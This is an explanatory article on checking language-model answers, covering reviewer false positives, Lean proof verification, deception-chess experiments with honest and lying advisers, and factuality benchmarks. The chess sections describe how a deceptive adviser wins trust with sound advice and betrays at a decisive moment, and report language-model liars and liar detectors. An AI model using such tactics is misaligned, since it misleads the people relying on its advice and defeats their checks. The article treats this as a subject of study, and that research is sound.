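# Checking language model answers against human judgement and later outcomes

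## What it means to check an answer

A language model is a program that learns to write from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, give advice or argue a case. Its answers tend to be fluent whether they are right or wrong. A reader who knows the subject may catch a mistake, but people mostly ask about things they do not know, and to them a persuasive wrong answer can look just like a correct one. Checking an answer means finding out whether it is correct by a method that does not depend on how convincing it sounds.

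Experts have this trouble too. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on the risks of AI to their field that grew out of a workshop in September 2025, warned that AI systems produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs, according to Clubic's *Une preuve produite par l'IA est-elle vraiment fiable ?* Since then, models have proved some very famous theorems. This arguably makes the sorting harder, because mathematicians can no longer safely ignore every machine-made proof of a famous conjecture, as they could when nearly all of them were wrong.

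### Three kinds of check

A fixed rule is a test that gives the same result whoever applies it. Examples include the answer key to a multiple-choice exam, a set of tests that software has to pass, and a chess engine strong enough to show that a recommended move loses. Most of the work is in writing the key or building the tests. After that, a check usually takes seconds, and a thousand checks take little more work than one. Fixed rules fail when the key contains errors, or when the model's training text included the key, so that a good score reflects memory. They also fail, less visibly, when the rule tests something slightly different from what its users care about. For example, software can pass every test and still crash on an input that the programmers forgot to try.

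Human judgement needs no answer key. Somebody reads the answer and decides whether it is correct, and since this works roughly for almost any question, people use it for most of them. Every answer takes a person's time, perhaps a minute for a member of the public rating a chatbot's reply and an hour or more for a specialist reading a legal memo. Some checks take years. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. The referees knew their check was incomplete. More often, reviewers go wrong by feeling sure because an answer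 is confident and detailed, which a wrong answer can be as easily as a right one.

One can also check forecasts, and advice that somebody acts on, by waiting to see what happens. This takes little labour, but the wait may be a day for a weather forecast or decades for a pension plan. A single outcome is also weak evidence. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, so measures such as the Brier score are informative only over many forecasts. With advice, there is the further difficulty that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A patient who follows a model's suggestion and recovers might have recovered anyway.

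In practice these checks overlap. An answer key often records an earlier expert's judgement, and a person may have to decide whether a forecast event happened. So it helps to know where a key came from before trusting it over a reviewer.

How best to check an answer depends on whether the question has a ground truth, who can find it, when they can find it, and whether later outcomes can be attributed to the answer. A ground truth is a correct answer that neither the model nor the person judging can change. "Which of these two drugs lowers blood pressure more?" has one. "Should the voting age be 16?" may not, although many of the claims people make in arguing about it do. Anyone with a calculator can find some ground truths, but others require a specialist with a laboratory. Sometimes people can find the ground truth only after somebody has had to act on the answer. Even then, it can be hard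 to tell whether the answer caused the outcome. For example, a company that takes a model's pricing advice and then has a good year has very little idea whether the advice was the reason.

### Accuracy, approval and false positives

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A reviewer without the answer key accepts 65 of the correct answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so 18 of the 83 accepted answers are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any judge.

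| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of answers that match the ground truth, is 70%. Human approval, the share that reviewers judge to be correct whether or not they are, is 83%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 18 out of 83, or about 22%. The 60% measures how often reviewers miss mistakes. The 22% matters more to people who read only the approved answers, and it would fall if the model improved, even if the reviewers did not.

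The reviewer reached the right verdict on 77 of the 100 answers, only 7 more than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

Approval depends on accuracy and on the reviewer's two acceptance rates:

approval = accuracy × (acceptance rate for correct answers) + (1 − accuracy) × (false positive rate)

With the figures above, the approval rate is 0.70 × 0.929 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.83. Suppose the developer changes the model and approval rises to 92%. If the reviewer's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers have stayed the same, accuracy must have risen to about 97%. But approval would also reach 92% if accuracy stayed at 70% and the wrong answers became more persuasive, so that the reviewer accepted 27 of the 30 instead of 18, a false positive rate of 90%. One cannot tell these cases apart from the approval rate alone.

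This matters because developers use approval to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favour. Ratings can rise because answers become more correct, or because they become more persuasive without becoming more correct. Finding out which of these a round of training mostly achieved requires ground truth, since nobody can count the wrong answers a reviewer accepted without knowing which answers were wrong. The usual approach is to measure the reviewer's error rates on questions with known answers and hope that they carry over to other questions. They may not, especially if training has changed what wrong answers look like.

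### A fixed rule at work in mathematics

Each step of a mathematical proof has to follow from what came before, so in principle a machine can check the whole proof. In practice, mathematicians write for one another, skip what seems obvious and build on results they have never checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". A proof assistant is a program that avoids the problem by requiring every step to be written in a formal language. The relevant one here is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks a proof for gaps against basic logical axioms. The kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow, regardless of how well the accompanying explanation is written.

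On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with any Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 came with some, by the count in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

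OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers, but that fraction is not an error rate, because it covers only problems found within a day, when hardly anyone had had time to read the papers. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports, and when Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own specialism, he found seven relevant and just one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the more than half that had no Lean verification, some of which he thinks will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts,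 while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

### What a proof checker guarantees

When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement at the head of the code follows from the axioms, even if the author was careless or dishonest, and even if no human can follow the argument. The kernel does not check whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so a person who can read both has to judge that.

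Xena gives an example of a formal statement that looks right and compiles but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more worrying. For instance, a theorem about "every even prime greater than 10" is true whatever it asserts, because no such numbers exist, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

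The OpenAI manuscripts had a cruder version of the problem. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases. Still, a reader who took a paper's main result as settled because it came with Lean code would have had no basis for doing so in roughly one case in eight.

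Reading a formal statement can also be hard work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, which would mean the paper gave readers the wrong explanation for a correct answer.

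OpenAI's model proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said of the 1,147-page prose proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem rules out unless further properties come with it. The objection is about whether the proof settles the prize question, which a kernel cannot check, and not about the proof's logic.

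Dividing the work of checking between people and programs can work well, as it did for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read, but people had to vouch only for a short statement and its definitions, and programs checked the rest. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's version, and several separately written checkers accepted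 the proof.

Running several checkers helps because any one of them can have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about number sequences, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both the bug and a separate flaw in nanoda. Agreement between checkers makes it very unlikely that a false proof will get through, but not impossible, particularly if whoever writes the proof is looking for flaws in the checkers.

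This kind of check now takes working mathematicians fairly little time, at least if they pay for a leading AI model. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes getting two joint papers into Lean within a month, and estimates that learning to confirm that his papers were formalised correctly takes roughly ten hours of classes. Formal acceptance by people still takes as long as it used to. On 22 November, a day after the certification, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

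## Chess advice from honest and lying advisers

A proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. Most advice comes without a checker, so people have to decide whether to trust the adviser instead. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using chess to study how well people can do this when the adviser knows far more than they do.

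In a design by Miller and colleagues, a player starts a chess game with one computer adviser that is much stronger than both the player and the opponent. A random draw decides whether the adviser wants the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds of the draw but not its result, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the adviser beats always obeying it. The player can therefore gain only by working out when to follow the advice. Miller and colleagues suggested having the player pick a move before hearing the advice and then choose between the two, so that an experimenter can see when the advice changed the player's move. The experimenter learns little from this in a nearly lost position, where the player may as well follow any advice.

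A hostile adviser that recommends an obvious blunder loses its influence for the rest of the game. It has to recommend sound moves while steering towards positions where a bad move looks good, but if its moves are too sound, the player may win without further help. A friendly adviser can also struggle to convince the player, because the strongest move can look very strange to a person, and a hostile adviser can copy anything the friendly one says to defend itself.

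### What an engine can grade

Chess suits this kind of study because a game ends in a result within hours and an engine can grade every move. An engine is a program that searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.50 means that the player to move has an advantage equivalent to a pawn and a half (Regan, 2024, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*). If the best move scores +0.50 and the player chooses one that scores −1.50, the player loses 200 centipawns.

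These scores are estimates, because the engine has to stop searching somewhere and a longer search sometimes changes the score. An endgame table gives the exact result, with perfect play, of each position it covers, because programmers build it by working backwards from every possible checkmate. The Nalimov tables, for instance, cover all endings with up to six pieces on the board. A game starts with 32, so for most of it an engine's estimate is the best grade available. Researchers have found inconsistencies in engines' scores, but for amateur games the estimates are easily good enough to show that a move was a blunder.

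Engine scores are less good at showing whether a move was good advice, because an engine assumes that both sides will go on to play well. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) argues that an expert's best move can lead a weaker player into positions they cannot handle, and that an adviser should allow for what the player is likely to do next. Similarly, the forum user Chris Land says that a sensible human player in a winning position with a queen and two extra pawns exchanges queens rather than keeping them on to win a third pawn. An honest adviser might therefore deliberately recommend the engine's second choice, and an experimenter who only counted centipawns would mark the advice down.

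### Game 1

The first people to try something like this used human advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested on Facebook that a chess player take advice from three experts, two of them lying. A user called Zane then organised games on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first game, from November 2023.

The player, Alex, was at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, where masters start at 2200. The advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest one, and Adam Yedidia and a user called aphyer were the liars. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told each adviser their role privately. The opponent was Komodo 12, a program officially rated 1600 on Chess.com, though Zane estimated its real strength at 1200 to 1300. All four talked in one online chat, and Alex sent the advisers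 a screenshot after each move. They used about two and a half of their three hours.

Alex won. A player rated 850 should score about 9% against an opponent rated 1250 under the standard rating formula, so the win is some evidence that the advice helped. The evidence is weak because the ratings were guesses and Komodo played badly, giving away pawns in the opening and another on move 28.

During the last few moves Yedidia admitted to being a liar and resigned, which left two candidates for the honest adviser. Alex thought there was a 70% chance that it was aphyer, but aphyer was the other liar. Yedidia, a much stronger player who also knew his own role, was 90% sure that Zane was the honest one.

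Both liars began by suggesting good moves. On move 17, Yedidia recommended a pawn advance that became White's first big mistake, and the others hardly objected. aphyer planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex later, but Komodo collapsed first.

On move 21 Alex had to choose between moving the queen to d5 and moving it to d3, which looked more passive. Zane recommended d5, and Yedidia seemed to agree. aphyer also thought d5 was clearly best, and so argued against it, making up a worry that the queen could get trapped there and saying that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex played the queen to d3. When the players checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that Black could in fact have trapped the queen on d5, and that d3 was the best move.

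The honest adviser recommended a mistake that might have lost the game, and aphyer, a liar, accidentally talked Alex out of it. If Alex had been able to check that move with an engine on the spot, the result would have given him good reason to trust aphyer more, but that trust would have been misplaced. On move 30, Zane proposed a pawn push that led to a simple winning endgame. Everyone was suspicious of it because it looked like a sacrifice, and Alex played something else.

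### Game 2

In the second game, the player, Max Thibodeaux, was new to chess. His opponent was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400, and his advisers were all rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. Conor Bekaert was honest, while Blake Young and Henri Lemoine lied. The group again had three hours.

Thibodeaux was unsure of chess notation, the letters and numbers players use to name moves. One of his first moves may have come from a misunderstanding with the advisers, and on move 15 he pushed a different pawn from the one they suggested. On move 22 Young told him to take a rook with his knight. Bekaert insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Thibodeaux was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. White captured his queen and gave checkmate on move 34.

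Afterwards Thibodeaux said he was sure Young had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when told there were two, he named Lemoine with 90% confidence. He was right about both but had lost his game, whereas Alex won despite misjudging his advisers. It is not clear when Thibodeaux became sure about Young. Losing his queen may well have convinced him, but by then it was too late to help.

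Forum readers disagreed about whether the player's trouble with notation spoiled the test. One argued that such confusion belonged in the test, because a person relying on much more expert advisers will be confused about basic things, and good advisers have to anticipate this. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest. Both could be right. A game with the same player and three honest advisers would have helped to separate the effect of the confusion from the effect of the lying, but nobody seems to have played one.

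The skill gap probably mattered more. Thibodeaux could not follow lines more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. Bekaert found it harder to justify his suggestions this way, since general principles can support a bad move about as easily as a good one.

### How much one move says about an adviser

One forum commenter estimated how much one could learn from a single recommended move about which of two engines is stronger, if nobody is lying. Ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a gap of 300 points is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, so chess has about ten distinguishable levels. The estimate treats a game as 30 separate contests, one per move. The stronger side's advantage grows in proportion to the number of moves, while luck grows only with the square root of that number. The gap on one move is therefore the gap over a whole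 game divided by √30 (about 5.5), which reduces the ten levels to fewer than two.

The standard rating formula turns this into percentages. A player who is *d* points stronger has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a gap of 300 points, the stronger engine's expected score is 85% over a game. On a single move, the gap shrinks to about 55 points and the expected score to 58%, not much better than chance. On the same assumptions, a perfect grader would need about 75 moves, or two and a half games, to be 95% sure which engine is stronger, and a person would need more.

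The commenter also considered the possibility that most moves are easy and the stronger player is the one who avoids blunders. In that case, most moves give no evidence of who is stronger, but a few critical ones give nearly as much as a whole game.

The calculation assumes that an adviser's moves are a fair sample of its quality, but a liar can choose when to give bad ones. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler game. The player opens two of many doors, advised by somebody who knows what is behind them. One door hides a big prize, one hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. If the first tip leads to the big prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give up the big prize just to keep the player from the small one. They then put a trap behind another door. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does much more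 harm than the big prize does good. A hostile adviser will now give away the big prize first to lead the player to the trap, so a good first tip no longer shows that the second can be trusted.

Good advice is evidence of good intentions only if giving it would defeat a liar's purpose. In chess, a liar can give a lot of good advice and still make the player lose, because one blunder can undo twenty good moves.

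This is partly why Richard Willis, another forum user, wanted to test players on separate positions instead of whole games. Over a whole game, the liars must tell the truth about most moves, because a player who catches one lie can ignore that adviser from then on. Willis also wanted positions where the right move is strategic, because players can check tactical moves too easily. Land described a similar variant, in which players discuss one move and then compare it with a hidden answer. Land expected almost any human advice to look deceptive against a reasonably strong opponent, whatever the adviser intended.

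Separate positions are much quicker to run, so they give more data per hour. But they test whether somebody can judge a move, and give little evidence of whether the same person would notice an adviser who was waiting for the right moment to lie.

### Is judging a move easier than finding one?

Alex thought he could judge moves that he would not have found himself. He said that finding the best move was hard, but that deciding whether a proposed move left him better off than the alternatives was much easier. He said he mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers, took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed, and avoided positions that looked risky. He believed that every move he made had come from at least one adviser, and that many were good moves he would never have considered. Whether people can judge work they could not have produced matters well beyond chess, because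 some plans for making AI safe rely on it.

Willis tested something closer to this in *AI debate* (2023), an exercise for forum readers. Willis wrote an argument about a chess position between two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive, and asked readers which move they would play without using an engine. The exercise was meant for fairly weak players, but a reader with a US rating of 2100 preferred the deceptive AI's move, as did readers rated about 1900 and 1450 on Chess.com. The 1450-rated reader spent over 20 minutes on it and at first sided with the truthful AI, but changed sides because its analysis ran too deep to follow and left out a strong move the reader had seen. At least two readers leaned towards the right move, though one did so mainly because it did not look like a move a human would think of, rather than because of the arguments.

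Willis admitted that the position was a poor choice, since both moves left Black better off and the difference between them was fairly small. Preferring the weaker move was therefore only a minor error.

The second position was a better test. Readers could question the two AIs, and Willis answered for both. The reader rated 1450 asked about several lines, tried a bluff, and settled on the move h4, with about 75% confidence that the AI recommending it was honest. An engine scored the honest AI's move at +2 pawns and h4 at −2. A pawn capture refuted h4, but the deceptive AI had dismissed that capture early on, and the reader never asked the honest AI about it. Even after seeing the engine's analysis, the reader could not tell why Black was winning six moves later, and said they would never have found the line in a real game.

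The claim that judging is easier than finding seems to fail here, at least for chess. One good reply is enough to show that a move is bad, but finding that reply means finding a strong move for the other side, which is the same kind of problem the player needed help with. Judging is much easier than finding when the refutation is a move or two long, but when it is six moves long, a weak player can only judge how plausible the explanation sounds. Alex's experience is consistent with this, because he was choosing among mostly sound moves and avoiding anything complicated. That policy was sensible, but it also led him to turn down Zane's winning pawn push.

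Zane thought Game 1 was mildly encouraging but gave several reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to AI. The advisers were only moderately better than the player, the session was short, and the liars spent the first half of the game giving mostly good advice. aphyer thought they could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if Komodo had held out for another 15 moves. A much stronger liar would also be unlikely to rescue the player by mistake.

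There was never enough data to settle the matter. Zane got no further than two games. In *Deception chess*, a recruitment post on Chess.com, LordWilmgaddark reported that few people had signed up, especially people strong enough to advise, and later added that the organiser had cancelled the experiment.

### Language models as advisers

Zane later said that language models could now fill all the roles. This was partly done in experiments from 2026, which covered both honest mistakes and lies.

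Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied honest mistakes in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They asked six models to explain chess moves to an intermediate player and split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop". Another model, acting as judge, checked the claims using an engine and other chess programs. When GPT-5.4 wrote its explanations without such tools, 22.0% of its checkable claims were wrong, compared with 9.2% when it had them. Without tools, the rates for the six models ranged from 10.8% to 55.5%. An earlier grading method, which also used a model judge, gave one explanation 4.9 out of 5 even though two of the explanation's three main claims were false.

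The models were also poor at recognising bad moves without a chess engine. Hebbar and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most of the bad moves and most of its criticisms are justified. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because 224 of the 265 moves they scored were sound, so a model that never criticised a move would have been right 84.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 out of 100 without an engine and 97.6 with one, and no model scored above 40.9 without one. As they point out, the gain mostly shows that models can report an engine's output. Newer models may do better unaided. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, reports that whether a model can detect when its own chess analysis is unreliable has had less attention than the same question about people.

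Among experiments on lying, the closest to a larger version of Deception Chess is *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). For each move, the chess engine Stockfish picked four candidates ranging from best to worst. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed the candidates and voted, without seeing the engine's grades. They played against a weakened Stockfish rated 2200. Le Mercier and colleagues ran 20 games with each arrangement, from the same 20 openings, and recorded the engine's score of the final position.

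| Who chose the moves | Median final score (centipawns) |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 0 |
| Four honest models | +198 |
| Three honest models and a weak but honest one | +91 |
| Three honest models and a liar | −116 |
| Three honest models and a more practised liar | −284.5 |
| The same, with every model warned that there might be a liar | +145 |
| Four honest models, with the same warning | +46.5 |

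A weak adviser did much less harm than a lying one, and with only 20 games, the drop from +198 to +91 could easily be chance. The warning helped a great deal when there was a liar, but it worsened play by about a pawn and a half when there was none, because honest models began to accuse one another and sometimes themselves.

With the more practised liar advising, the group chose the best move on 61.5% of turns, down from 69.1%, but the median game ended almost five pawns worse. This fits the commenter's second scenario, in which a few bad moves decide the game, and suggests that an adviser's average accuracy can look nearly normal even when the advice is very harmful.

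Gemini 3.1 Pro was also poor at spotting liars, missing 61% of them when it read complete discussions and had to say who was lying. A much smaller model that Le Mercier and colleagues had trained to detect liars flagged the practised liar on only 34% of turns. This detector was still useful when one model stayed the liar for a whole game, because it could watch the same adviser over many turns and remove a suspect for good. It removed the liar in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, and removed only one honest model across all the games. The median score rose to +262.

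Alex could remember who had recommended move 17, but the models doing the voting saw each position with no memory of earlier moves or discussions. In the other games with a liar, a randomly chosen model played the liar each turn.

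## Factual answers checked against keys and sources

Before a model can be graded on a question such as which town a musician comes from, somebody has to look up the answer and write it into a key. The key is only useful if the question has one answer and that answer stays the same. Chess moves don't need a key, because an engine can grade even a move that nobody has played before.

### Choosing questions with one answer

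*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI that soon became a standard test. Writers had to word each question so that it had only one correct answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so a writer had to ask for the city or the company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season, because a later season might change the answer. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

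The questions also had to be hard, so writers tried each one on OpenAI's models and could use it only if at least one of four answers was wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and favouring questions that three leading models had all got wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four tests from Google, one of which contains only questions that five freely downloadable models all failed. A model that scores 75% on such a test therefore probably does much better on the questions people usually ask.

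Scores have risen quickly anyway. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models take this test without web access. Haas and colleagues found that models with web access answer nearly every question correctly. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that the best FACTS scores in March 2026 were 78.9% for questions answered from memory, 85.6% for questions that need web searches and 76.2% for answers based on a supplied document. The fourth FACTS test, on images, is harder, and in December 2025 no model scored above 47% on it.

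### Scoring "I don't know"

A grader, usually another language model, compares each answer with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader should mark a reply as incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk scored too, and as not attempted if it recommends looking up the answer online.

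The way declined answers are scored makes a large difference. Suppose a model knows 50 of 100 answers and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It gets 50 right and none wrong if it declines to guess, but on average 60 right and 40 wrong if it guesses. Guessing therefore raises plain accuracy from 50% to 60%, but it also gives the person asking 40 false answers where the model could have admitted it didn't know.

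SimpleQA's own summary score, the F-score, averages two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The average is a harmonic mean, which works out as

F = 2 × correct answers / (questions + attempts)

In the example, guessing lowers the model's F-score from 67% to 60%, so the metric discourages these guesses. But a guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. If each guess had a 40% chance of being right, the model would get 70 questions right and 30 wrong, and its F-score would rise to 70%.

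Wei and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty *p* for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. The choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary, but it should be much higher for questions about drug doses than for pub quiz questions.

These results from Haas and colleagues, in per cent, show how much the ranking depends on the score. The last column applies a penalty of one point.

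| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | +2.9 |

GPT-4o gave nearly twice as many correct answers as Claude Opus 4, but nearly four times as many wrong ones. It scores higher on accuracy and F-score, but much lower once the scoring deducts points for wrong answers.

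The same thing happens with current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from October 2026, deducts one point for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but came third with a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, and its published figures imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, the best models scored barely above zero.

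The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. A model that got 98 questions right and two wrong would have a rate of 100%.

Evaluators can also try to stop models abstaining. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and refusals fell from 15% on average to under 1%. This makes it easier to compare models' factual knowledge, but the scores no longer show whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer, which may matter more to somebody who cannot check it.

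### When the key is wrong

To estimate how many of SimpleQA's keys were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. That person's answers differed in substance from the key on 41 of them. In 13 cases the person had misread a source or left out part of the answer. The other 28 differences came from faults in the question or the key, an error rate of about 3%. For example, one question did not say whether it meant driving or flying distance, reputable sources disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. The true rate may be higher, because all three people could have relied on the same mistaken web page.

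Haas and colleagues at Google in effect audited OpenAI's test. After removing duplicates and balancing topics, they had 1,218 questions, of which they discarded 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or sources disagreed about the answer. This is four times OpenAI's estimate, but both figures may be about right. A model that gives the true answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong, so selecting questions that leading models fail also selects questions with wrong keys. Cleaning the test and grading numbers more sensibly together raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%.

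A few wrong answer keys make little difference when models score 40%, but they can account for a large share of the apparent errors when scores are near 100%. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, put the SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The first objection is fair, but if 3% of the keys are wrong, they account for only about a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked wrong in February.

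Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the correct answers. The share of correct answers that weren't fully supported rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy improved. An answer can also be wrong when the link goes to the right page. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but named the wrong river.

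### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Most chatbot replies run to several paragraphs, and no answer key covers every sentence, so evaluators usually check the claims one at a time. A model splits the text into claims that can be true or false on their own, so that "She won it again in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911". It then searches a fixed collection of documents or the web for evidence on each claim, and rates the claim as supported or not. The simplest overall score is the share of claims that are supported, called claim-level accuracy.

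FActScore (2023) did this for biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. SAFE (2024) had a model run Google searches instead, and its score also gave credit for the number of supported facts, so a tested model could not do well by writing one safe sentence. Hebbar and colleagues checked chess explanations in the same way, using a chess engine for evidence. Researchers also use the method on persuasive political messages.

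Each step can fail. Splitting a sentence can drop a qualification that made it true, and a search can return bad evidence. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that campaigns now write web content specifically for chatbots to repeat. A checker that searches the web might find the same page that misled the chatbot and rate the claim as supported.

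Averaging the ratings can also hide how many answers contain errors and how serious those errors are. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. In practice errors tend to cluster, so more answers are error-free, but a 95% average still makes answers seem much more reliable than they are. An average also gives a wrong deadline the same weight as a wrong middle name.

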